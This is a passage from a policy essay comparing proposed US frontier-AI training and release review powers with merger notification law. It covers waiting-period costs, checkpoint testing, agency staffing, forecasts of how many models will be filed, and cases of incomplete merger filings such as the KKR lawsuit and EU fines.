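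The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

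*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this a "visibility bill" with a big stick attached. That is a fair description, but the power would be hard to use before a training run. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An official with a plan and a compute estimate could rarely show that such a risk was present or impending. The bill's definitions also leave out planned compute. The power is better suited to a finished model that has done badly in tests.

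The same section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Commerce would probably have had to find another justification for its export controls on Anthropic, or use the slower procedure with a hearing. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

Anthropic's draft bill takes the American approach to mergers further. Commerce would have to make a detailed case in court that the AI model poses a risk. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. In a merger case, the judge weighs the harm of blocking the merger and the harm of allowing it. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects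 that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the AI model alone.

An agency that has to go to court can still be effective. The FTC and DOJ have to, and they still stop or change many mergers. But they have a waiting period and a second request to help them gather evidence, and a century of decisions about what makes a merger unlawful. A new AI agency would have no such decisions to rely on. If the developer could also release the model while the agency prepared its petition, the court would often rule too late.

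A release licence like the MONITOR Act's puts the burden on the developer, because the model would stay off the market if the agency did nothing. Merger law instead lets a deal proceed if the agency does nothing. American companies may close when the waiting period expires, and EU law treats a deal as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement but not the test that a model would have to pass, which would matter more than the length of the review.

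The SAFE AI draft would require models to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Besides imposing the input limits described earlier, CAISI could require a company to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". Both kinds of limit work differently from a waiting period. Suppose a company has agreed to use at most three times its previous model's training compute. It could start a run at twice that model's compute at any time, but a run at five times would break the limit however long the company waited.

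Compute limits are easier to apply before training than capability limits, because the company can only forecast what the new model will be able to do. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, without the 18-month delay that applies to most of the draft.

Senate negotiators have also considered a blocking power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Reuters reported in September. The draft would combine that power with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires reasonable precautions. Courts usually apply one after something has gone wrong, so by itself it gives an agency little to decide before training.

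*Certified Safe* (2024) is the proposal closest to merger review at the start of a run. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would need a Training Authorization from the regulator before starting. The authorization would specify the model, the training timeline and how capable the developer expects the model to be as training proceeds, and confirm that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list requirements for deployment. The developer would plan an experiment to meet each one and could deploy the model only after passing.

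The proposal acknowledges a weakness in the aircraft comparison. Engineers know a great deal about what makes an aircraft safe, but nobody has a complete list of requirements for a frontier model or reliable experiments to test them all. This matters much more for the decision to deploy than for the decision to train. Before training, the regulator would mostly check things that already exist, such as who can access the weights and how the developer would detect an intruder. It could refuse permission because of poor security without having to predict what the model could do.

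| System | Who decides | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| US merger law | A federal court, at the agency's request | The merger may substantially lessen competition |
| EU merger law | European Commission | The merger would significantly impede effective competition |
| Biden's order and the 2024 proposed rule | Nobody | None, information only |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | Imminent catastrophic risk |
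| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The model poses a catastrophic risk, and the court has considered the harm of blocking it |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI draft | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Government safety standards, unacceptable danger, and limits on growth |
| *Certified Safe* | The regulator | Before training, agreed safety and security measures; before deployment, a list of requirements |

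### What a wait would cost

Larch and Tern can keep selling pumps while they wait for the FTC, but a developer with a finished data centre may have expensive chips sitting idle.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI training, and each costs $2 an hour. If all of them stand idle for 30 days, the cost is

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $144 million

or $4.8 million a day. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, the same cluster completes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. An idle month would therefore roughly double both the time and the computing cost of a run at the American threshold. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes about 290 days, it would add a tenth.

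If the developer used the chips for other work worth half the rental price, the loss would be $72 million. The rental price also includes electricity, and idle chips use less of it. But the figure leaves out the cost of releasing the model a month later. If every American developer had to wait, none would fall behind another, but a foreign rival might gain a month on all of them.

The developer can avoid most of the cost of waiting by filing before the cluster is ready. Installing and testing 100,000 chips takes months, and the developer has already chosen the model's approximate size by then. If the cluster will be ready on 1 May and the developer files on 15 March, the 30 days end on 14 April. If the agency doesn't object, the wait leaves no chips idle.

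Now suppose that on 14 April the agency asks about security. The developer takes ten days to answer, and the agency takes another 14 to decide. Training starts on 8 May, and the week's delay costs $33.6 million. If the developer had filed on 1 March, the same questions would have caused no delay. Because the agency might ask questions, developers have a reason to file early, as long as the law lets them.

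A developer that already has a cluster can file while its previous run is still going. A developer that changes its plans late, perhaps because a new method worked unexpectedly well, is harder to accommodate. Small changes to a plan should not restart the wait. A change large enough to require an amended notice could start a new, shorter wait, such as ten days.

A ten-month investigation, like those in merger law, would cost a developer about $1.5 billion in idle computing, and few would wait that long. The agency would have even more bargaining power than the FTC, because a developer losing $4.8 million a day might accept almost any condition to get a quick answer. This is a strong reason to cap the total wait.

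### When the clock should start

Merger law lets companies file before they have a final contract, provided that they intend in good faith to complete the deal. A pre-training rule could similarly let a developer file before its plans are final, once it has chosen the cluster, an approximate model size, the main sources of data and its security measures. A filing made six months before training would contain too many guesses, while one made a week before would leave the agency no time to ask questions.

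The waiting period also needs a clear starting point. Under the HSR system, staff often discover that a document is missing from a filing only months later, when they read the response to a second request. Because the filing was incomplete, the waiting period never began, and the agencies have made some companies start again. For a developer, that could mean stopping a training run already under way.

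An AI law could give the agency five working days to reject an incomplete notice. If the agency didn't reject it in that time, the waiting period would run from the day the notice arrived. The law could penalize developers that left something out on purpose.

If the agency does nothing by the deadline, the developer should normally be allowed to start the run. This would protect developers from a slow agency, but the wait would serve no purpose if the agency couldn't review reports in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate a model before release but doesn't let it block the release, and that allows the developer to release the model if CAISI misses the deadline.

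The history of drug regulation offers some support for a deadline that lawmakers can revise. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. But the FDA had drugs to study, whereas there is no model to test before a training run, and 30 days should be enough to check security, ask about the plan and find testers. If the AI agency found a specific security problem, it might get one 30-day extension, with written reasons. The total would be 60 days, the same as the two statutory periods in the HSR Act combined, and the agency and developer should not be able to lengthen it through timing agreements.

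### Checkpoints during the run

A single wait before training comes when the agency knows least. The alternative is to test the model at checkpoints, which are copies the developer saves during the run. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at these points to find out how predictable and manageable the training is.

Suppose a developer with the same 100,000 chips plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 87 days. It agrees to test copies of the model at 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on about days 29 and 58. Training continues during the tests, so the main burden is the computation they require. If each test takes ten days, the first results arrive on day 39, when training has used about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

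The results can then be compared with the forecast in the notice. Say the developer expected the first copy to complete 10–20% of a set of simulated network attacks. The run continues if it completes 15%, but if it completes 50%, the developer has to tell the agency at once and pause. A three-day pause would cost $14.4 million, a tenth of the cost of the idle month. Officials would also have a specific reason to worry at that point, which they would rarely have before the run starts.

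Testing at checkpoints also has limits. A copy from the middle of pretraining may not follow instructions well, so a test could miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out. The testers would have to fine-tune the copy first, which takes time and skill. Abilities can also change quickly during reinforcement learning, which comes after the last pretraining checkpoint, so that stage would need at least one checkpoint too. A developer that had already spent $100 million on a run would also resist a pause much more than it would resist questions about its plan before training.

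The agency would also need the power to order a pause if the developer refused to pause voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development, but they require an imminent catastrophe, and an unexpected score in a simulated attack may fall well short of that. A law with checkpoints would need a lower standard, such as a result far above the forecast, for a short pause. It could keep the stricter standard for a long suspension.

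Checkpoints during training can't fully replace the wait before it, because the developer needs good security before the first copy worth stealing exists. The wait could be a short one to check security, mostly while the cluster is still being built, followed by tests during the run. This would cost developers much less than a long review at the start and give the agency better evidence.

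## Can an agency keep up with the filings it receives?

A filing rule can fail even when every company obeys it, if the agency has too few people to read the filings. The merger agencies cope with about 2,000 deals a year mainly by setting aside nine in ten without an investigation. An AI agency would receive far fewer notices, but it might have to study most of them closely.

### How the agencies sort 2,000 deals

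Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Both sides of a deal usually file, so the agencies received 3,851 filings.

The FTC's Premerger Notification Office handles the paperwork for both agencies. The FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* allots the equivalent of 17 full-time staff to premerger notification. At about 227 filings per person a year, or roughly one per working day, staff have time to check each form but not to study the industry involved.

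Staff at both agencies look through the filings for deals that might harm competition. In fiscal 2025 they assigned 189 deals to one of the agencies for investigation, or 9.7% of those in which they could have issued a second request. They issued second requests in 41, or 2.1%. They took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act. Five led to lawsuits and five to settlements, and the companies abandoned four and restructured four. The FTC's 224 merger enforcement staff can therefore concentrate on a few dozen cases.

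The agencies look most closely at the largest deals. They investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and issued second requests in four. They investigated seven of the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million and issued no second requests. But they investigated seven of the 61 deals worth between $100 million and $150 million, so they don't choose which deals to investigate by size alone.

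| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early terminations granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 3.0% | 1,102 |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 51 | 2.6% | 1,220 |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 45 | 2.2% | 1,170 |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 |
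| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 |

Second requests can fall for reasons other than an overloaded agency. Companies reported almost the same number of deals in 2024 and 2025, but second requests fell from 59 to 41. Enforcement actions also fell, from the 32 that the FTC announced for 2024 to 18 in 2025. But a new administration took office during fiscal 2025, and the deals may have been less risky.

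### The 2021 surge

Reported deals more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021. In February 2021 the agencies suspended early termination of the waiting period, which gave staff the full 30 days for every deal. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then acting chair of the FTC, blamed an unprecedented number of filings during a change of leadership and a pandemic, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC and DOJ Temporarily Suspend HSR Early Terminations*.

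In August 2021 the head of the FTC's competition bureau, Holly Vedova, said the surge in merger filings was "straining the agency's capacity" to investigate deals before the legal deadlines (Competition Policy International's *FTC Says It Is Struggling To Keep Up with Merger Filings* (2021)). The FTC began sending form letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time, telling them that the investigation remained open and that they would be merging at their own risk. The letters gave the FTC no new power, since it could already challenge a completed merger, but companies could take less reassurance from the end of the waiting period.

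FTC commissioner Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, doubted that the number of filings explained the agency's delays. She pointed out that companies had reported an average of 359 deals a month from 1996 to 2000, compared with 273 in the year before the letters. DOJ also seemed to be reviewing its deals on time. Wilson suspected that the FTC was preparing to treat many more mergers as suspect, and warned that doing so for even 10–15% of deals would cause a backlog.

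The comparison with the 1990s is weaker than it looks, because the filing threshold was much lower before 2001 and many of those deals were small. The second-request figures don't fit Wilson's suspicion well either. At the 2020 rate, the agencies would have issued about 104 second requests in 2021, but they issued 66. That could mean that staff had no time for the rest, or that the boom brought in a larger share of harmless deals. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

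Wilson's doubts fit the later years better. Workload may explain why the agencies suspended early termination, but it can't explain why the suspension lasted four years. Filings fell back to a normal level in fiscal 2023, and the agencies didn't resume early termination until March 2025.

The number of filings also doesn't measure how much work each case takes. DOJ's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* reports that its Antitrust Division reviewed 158 terabytes of data in fiscal 2022 and 343 in fiscal 2025, although reported mergers fell by more than a third over the same period. These totals include data from lawsuits against companies such as Google. Documents often wait several weeks before lawyers can read them, and senior officials meet regularly to decide which to load next. A wait of several weeks would be a serious problem in any review with a 30-day limit, though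 an agency requesting funds has reason to emphasize its workload.

Better evidence that staffing affects enforcement comes from another part of DOJ's work. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments*, a 2023 paper, examines DOJ's closure of four of its seven antitrust field offices in 2013. DOJ closed them to save money, so the timing probably had little to do with how local companies were behaving. The paper cites a finding that antitrust cases then fell sharply in the 23 affected states and territories but not elsewhere. The offices mainly handled criminal cases such as price-fixing, so the finding doesn't measure the effect of a surge in merger filings, but it does suggest that an agency with fewer people brings fewer cases instead of just taking longer over each one.

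### Fees and shorter forms

Filing fees can make an agency's funding grow with its workload. In 2026 the HSR fee ranges from $35,000 for deals below $189.6 million to $2.46 million for those of about $5.9 billion or more. A 2022 law made the scale steeper, and in fiscal 2025 the agencies collected $564 million, about $254 million more than the old fees would have raised. The 66 deals in the top band, 3% of all deals, paid more than a quarter of the fees.

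Merger filing fees brought in more than the FTC and DOJ spent on all their antitrust work ($218 million and $244 million, respectively). But an agency can't necessarily spend what it collects. DOJ's half of the fees exceeded its funding from Congress by $49 million, and it needed new legislation to use the excess.

The FTC's budget meanwhile shrank. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed cutting competition staff from 600 to 549, and Congress gave the agency the $383.6 million it requested. By June 2026 its chairman was asking for about $43 million more, partly to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals (MLex, 2026). An AI law that charges developers a fee should therefore let the agency keep the money and spend it in later years.

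The European Commission instead reduces the paperwork for deals that are unlikely to harm competition, for example when two competitors would have a combined market share below 20%. Under this simplified procedure, companies can file a shorter form, and the Commission normally clears the deal with a short decision. Companies whose businesses don't overlap at all can also skip the usual talks before filing. Most filings now use the simplified procedure, though the Commission can return a deal to the normal one if it finds a problem.

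Market share is a better guide to competitive harm than the price of the deal, though the companies have to define the market before they can calculate it. There is no equally good measure of an AI model's potential harm before training. Eligibility for a short form could instead depend on what the agency has already checked. A developer might qualify if it used the same data centre and security measures as in its last reviewed run, and no more than twice the compute of a model that had passed its tests. The agency would then need to read only about the changes.

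### How many training runs would there be?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each compute threshold. They started with 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, and projected the total compute used for AI. The historical data implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while another forecast implied 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight:

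(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided it among models of different sizes. In the historical data, a group whose models were ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. Each of those models also needed ten times as much, so each size group had about the same number of models.

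The result depends heavily on the share of compute that goes to the largest model. Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and the largest model takes 20% of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 12 models averaging 7.5 × 10²⁵. If the largest model takes 10%, the same compute is enough for about 24 models of half that size. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the largest model's share between 5% and 50%.

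The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year. The ranges in brackets contain 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Subtracting one year's median from the next gives about 40 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figures are about 23 and 34.

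Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than they suggest because they had used data from the same years to build the model, and some of the ranges are very wide.

The forecast for the 10²⁶ threshold now looks too high. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used less compute than that, which suggests that a leading developer can release many advanced models without reaching the threshold. Other developers may use more compute, so one company's figures don't prove the forecast wrong. The disclosure has less effect on the forecast for 10²⁵, since many of the same models may exceed that lower threshold.

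The number of pre-training reports would also differ from the number of released models. Developers would have to report runs that fail and runs that produce models they keep in-house. But the forecast includes models worldwide, and an American agency would receive reports only on those covered by American law. One notice could also cover several models made from the same base. Forty notices a year is a reasonable working figure for an American threshold of 10²⁵, but the true number could easily be half or twice that.

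Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far, their median forecast is that it would cover 14–16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. A steady caseload would help an agency plan its hiring. But the threshold would rise each time someone trained a larger model, even if models below it remained dangerous. An agency could still keep a fixed threshold for who has to file and use a moving one to decide which notices need a full review.

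### Few filers, scarce experts

An AI agency that received 40 notices a year would have about a hundredth as many filings as the merger agencies, but the average filing would take more work. Most mergers need only a brief review, while a large share of frontier training runs would raise serious questions about security or dangerous abilities. A better comparison is with the merger agencies' second requests, of which there were 41 in 2025. The FTC and DOJ have hundreds of people to handle them.

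A pre-training review would still be much smaller than a merger investigation, because there is less to examine before training. Suppose 30 of the 40 notices are routine and take two weeks of one person's time. The other ten each need five people for six weeks. The total is

30 × 2 + 10 × 5 × 6 = 360 weeks of work

or about eight full-time staff, if each works 45 weeks a year.

But the notices won't arrive evenly. If 40 arrive at random over a year, the monthly average is between three and four, but there is about an even chance that at least one month will have seven or more. Developers who receive a new generation of chips at the same time will probably file at about the same time. Three difficult notices in one month would need 15 people, almost twice the average. They would also need the right mix of specialists, since an expert on protecting model weights can't easily replace a biologist.

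A rule change can also cause a rush of filings. A longer HSR form took effect on 10 February 2025, and companies reported 213 deals that month and 75 in March.

Existing AI agencies have enough people for a small review team, but most already have other work. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who mainly test models and do research. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but their work also included research funding and innovation policy. In the US, Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

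The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI far more resources. It authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, fees from large developers, and pay above the normal government scale for technical experts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. The annual $100 million is almost half of what the FTC spent on all its antitrust work in 2025. However, CAISI would also have to evaluate models, write standards and license outside auditors, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

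The Institute for Security and Technology thinks $100 million would buy less than it might seem. Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training it, so chips are not the main constraint. CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who know how to evaluate frontier models, and would need secure computers for classified work. It would also be starting several new kinds of work at once, all needing the same experts.

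The small number of developers does help. The Institute counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government staff could assess them directly, which might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private auditors. A reviewer who reads five or six notices a year from the same company would also learn how it works and recognize an unusual plan. But many reviewers would have worked for these companies or might want to later, so the Institute recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for people moving between government and the labs.

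Developers could pay for such a team without much difficulty. If pre-training review cost $20 million a year, the average fee for 40 notices would be $500,000. That is about 0.4% of the $140 million computing cost of a 10²⁶ run in the earlier example, but 3.6% of the cost of a 10²⁵ run. Charging higher fees for larger runs, as HSR does for larger mergers, would be fairer to small developers.

### What happens when the agency runs out of time

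Under OpenAI's June 2026 framework, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it. The Institute's main warning is that such a requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI can finish its evaluations on time. The review would be weakest when several companies finished models at once and officials had the most to check. The Institute recommends either funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

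Missing a review deadline does less damage before training than before release. Officials can keep asking questions after a run begins, much as the FTC kept merger investigations open after the waiting period ended in 2021. But they can't undo the theft of a model, so a busy agency should check security first, within the waiting period, and leave questions about the model's likely abilities until the run is under way.

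An automatic extension for overload is riskier because the agency could come to depend on it. The merger agencies did something similar when they kept early termination suspended long after the surge had passed. Developers would also pay for the government's failure to hire enough people, at $4.8 million a day for the idle cluster in the earlier example. If a law allows such an extension at all, it could set a ten-day limit and require the agency to tell Congress each time it uses one.

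## Do filers tell the agency what it needs to know?

An agency with enough staff to read every filing can still miss a harmful deal if the merging companies leave out important facts. The companies know more about the deal than the agency does, and they choose the first documents it sees.

### What an HSR filing contains

On the standard HSR form, each company provides the merger agreement, its financial reports, its subsidiaries and main shareholders, and its American revenue by standard industry code. If both companies have revenue under the same code, they also say where they sell, and the buyer lists similar businesses it bought in the past five years. They don't have to explain how they compete.

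Industry codes show only roughly which companies compete. In the pump merger, Larch and Tern would both report revenue under the code for making pumps, but so would companies that make pumps for oil wells. FTC staff couldn't tell from the code that Larch and Tern were the only serious bidders for large municipal pumps.

The agencies are more likely to learn this from the companies' own documents. Item 4(c) of the form covers studies and reports prepared by or for officers and directors to assess what the deal means for competition, market shares or sales growth. Item 4(d) adds the memoranda used to sell the company, market analyses by bankers and other advisers, and estimates of the savings from merging. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), a complaint discussed below, calls these among the most important documents that merging companies submit.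 A company that withholds one must explain why, so that the agencies can judge whether it was entitled to do so.

Companies write these documents to decide whether a deal is worth the price. Suppose Larch's lawyers tell the FTC that eight companies make municipal pumps. Three months earlier, Larch's board had read a report that Tern was the only rival Larch regularly lost contracts to, and that prices could rise by 6% after the merger. The lawyers' statement may be literally true, but whoever wrote the report had a strong reason to describe the competition accurately, because the board was about to spend $900 million.

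Internal documents can mislead too. An executive who wants the board to approve a deal may promise market dominance that the deal won't deliver. Antitrust lawyers also warn deal teams that the agencies will read their reports, so careful writers avoid the word "dominate". The documents are probably most reliable on ordinary details that nobody thinks to hide, such as which rival's bids Larch tracks.

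### The case against KKR

In January 2025 DOJ sued KKR, a private equity firm that had been required to make more than 100 HSR filings since 2021. It alleged that KKR broke the filing rules in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. KKR had allegedly altered documents in eight deals, omitted documents in ten and failed to file at all in two. (Four of the deals had both altered and missing documents.)

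The most detailed allegations concern Emsi, a company that analyses the labour market. KKR already owned a leading competitor, Burning Glass, when it bought Emsi for about $350 million in 2021. According to DOJ, KKR submitted two Item 4 documents and left out 28. Some of the missing ones described a "two-player market" and discussed possible price increases after the merger.

DOJ also says that KKR changed one of the documents it did submit. A KKR partner circled the "Competitive Behavior" section of a chart and wrote "need to revise for HSR purposes". A subordinate then deleted the whole row, although KKR's investment committee had already seen it. After the deal closed, a consultant hired by KKR recommended raising prices by about 20% on average, partly because there was less competition.

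In another deal, KKR allegedly deleted 40 of a document's 48 pages. When it bought Lynx, which sells fuel and other services to private aircraft, it allegedly submitted five documents and omitted 29. One KKR employee told a colleague, "I've always been told less is more", and the colleague agreed.

DOJ became suspicious of a later purchase partly because the filing contained so little. In March 2022 KKR filed to buy TalentNeuron, whose most significant competitor was the merged Emsi and Burning Glass, and again submitted only two Item 4 documents. After DOJ staff pointed out how few there were, KKR withdrew the filing and refiled with two more, including a report to the investment committee. According to DOJ, the executive who certified the first filing had attended a presentation of that report immediately before signing. A subpoena later produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned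 the deal.

No court has ruled on these allegations. DOJ says KKR admitted in 2021 that it had not filed for two deals, and in 2023 that it had submitted an altered Emsi document. KKR called the two missing filings inadvertent. The main dispute is over intent and how much the documents mattered.

KKR's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2025) argued that the Act requires only a reasonable number of important documents, and that the FTC's rules were vague and its guidance inconsistent. KKR called the errors immaterial and the possible penalties "draconian", according to Law360's *United States Of America v. KKR & Co. Inc. et al*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) replied that it didn't have to prove each missing document was necessary for the review.

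DOJ's position is easier to apply. If the government had to show that a missing document would have changed its decision, it would need to reconstruct an investigation that never took place. But KKR has a point about proportion, because the same daily penalty can apply to a forgotten slide and a deleted chapter. A court could deal with this by setting a lower penalty for the slide.

KKR settled with DOJ for $250 million on 26 August 2026. DOJ had sought $650 million (Claims Journal, 2026), but the settlement is still more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty (Cooley, *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations*, 2026). The court approved an initial order two days after the settlement (Nixon Peabody, *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*, 2026). The final judgment needs separate approval after a public comment period of at least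 60 days (U.S. Department of Justice, *Stipulation and Order*, 2026).

KKR strongly disagreed with DOJ's account in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), saying that it had acted in good faith and that its filing process was "consistent with industry practice". If KKR is right about the industry, other companies' filings may have similar gaps, which would worry the agencies more than one firm's misconduct.

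KKR also said that outside law firms would reimburse the whole penalty. That weakens the lesson for KKR but may strengthen it for the law firms, which prepare filings for many companies.

### Earlier American cases

DOJ and the FTC had previously collected much smaller penalties for missing documents. Automatic Data Processing paid $2.97 million in 1996, Blackstone $2.785 million in 1999, Hearst $4 million in 2001 and Iconix $550,000 in 2007. All four companies settled, so these cases also establish little about intent.

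The Hearst case resembles the allegations about Emsi. Hearst owned a database of drug information that pharmacies and hospitals use, and in 1998 it bought its main competitor. The FTC learned that documents were missing from Hearst's filing only after the deal had closed and customers had complained of large price increases. Besides the penalty for the filing, Hearst agreed to sell the business it had bought and to give up $19 million in profits. The incomplete filing had in effect left the FTC trying to separate two merged companies, as it had to do before 1978.

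### Misleading answers in Europe

Companies explain much more in their own words in a European merger filing than in an American one. They describe the markets they compete in, estimate market shares and answer the European Commission's written questions. The best-known European cases are therefore about what companies told the Commission rather than documents they left out.

| Company and year of decision | Subject of the incorrect or misleading information | Fine |
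|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | Whether it could match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts | €110 million |
| General Electric, 2019 | Its development of a larger offshore wind turbine | €52 million |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | A research project linked to a business that had to be sold | €7.5 million |
| Kingspan, 2026 | Market and bidding data, research, and the board's involvement | €40 million |

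Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it couldn't reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. The approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible, so the case doesn't show that Facebook's wrong information changed the outcome.

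General Electric told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. A third party told the Commission that the company was offering customers a much larger machine. General Electric withdrew its filing and submitted a corrected one, and the Commission approved the deal without conditions. The false answer could still have harmed the Commission's review, at about the same time, of a merger between two other turbine makers, Siemens and Gamesa, because the Commission needed to know what their competitors were planning.

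Sigma-Aldrich had to sell part of its laboratory chemicals business so that Merck could buy the company. Sigma-Aldrich failed to disclose a research project closely connected to the part being sold. An omission like this can undermine a remedy even when the agency has correctly identified the problem, because the new owner may not get everything it needs to compete.

The Kingspan fine came five years after the review. Kingspan, a building materials company, had planned to buy its competitor Trimo but dropped the deal. According to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026), the Commission found four infringements and concluded that Kingspan had been at least negligent. The Commission can reach that conclusion without proving that anyone lied.

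KKR also faces a European case over its purchase of Telecom Italia's fixed-line network. In October 2026 the Commission sent it formal charges, taking the preliminary view that KKR gave incorrect or misleading information about long-term agreements that let other companies use the network. The Commission had approved the deal unconditionally in May 2024 and opened the investigation in July 2025 after third parties complained, according to Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026). KKR said in 2025 that it had provided "specific and accurate information", Mobile Europe reported. The Commission has not yet made a final decision.

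Outsiders helped expose several of these cases. Customers had seen General Electric's turbine, and Facebook itself announced the change at WhatsApp. Most of what an AI developer would report before training stays inside the company, so outsiders would be much less likely to notice a false statement about it.

### How common is it?

Nobody can work out from the detected cases how many filings are incomplete, because those cases are mostly ones where concealment failed. A successful omission prevents the investigation that would have uncovered it. If Larch leaves out the board report and the FTC sees nothing worrying in the rest of the filing, the FTC never issues the second request that would have forced Larch to produce the report.

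The 16 KKR deals don't establish a general rate either, because DOJ looked closely at one company it already suspected, and KKR files far more often than most companies.

An agency could better estimate the share of filings that are incomplete by auditing some at random. Suppose it picked 40 closed deals a year and asked for every report about the deal that the buyer's board had received. If four of the 40 filings had been incomplete, the best estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. A few years of audits would narrow that range, and the possibility of an audit would give every filer a reason to be careful.

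Economic theory suggests that an agency could also deter omissions by assuming that any missing document is damaging. A company whose document is only mildly embarrassing would then do better to submit it. Only companies with worse documents would stay silent, so officials would become more suspicious of silence, until almost everyone disclosed.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this idea in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. That player was paid more if the other player guessed high. Players tended to report high numbers and withhold low ones. Guessers who heard nothing weren't suspicious enough, and on average they guessed too high.

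Merger officials are more experienced than the players were and can ask questions, but their task is harder because they often don't know whether a document exists. DOJ noticed the thin TalentNeuron filing when it already had reason to look at KKR's labour market businesses. An official with a few minutes for each filing may assume that one with two documents describes a simple deal.

### The dispute over a longer form

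In 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer HSR form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. Companies had to describe where they competed with each other and whether one supplied the other, and explain the reasons for the deal. The form also extended the document search to the person leading the deal team, who might not be an officer or director, and required companies to submit some regular business reports that the chief executive or board had received in the past year.

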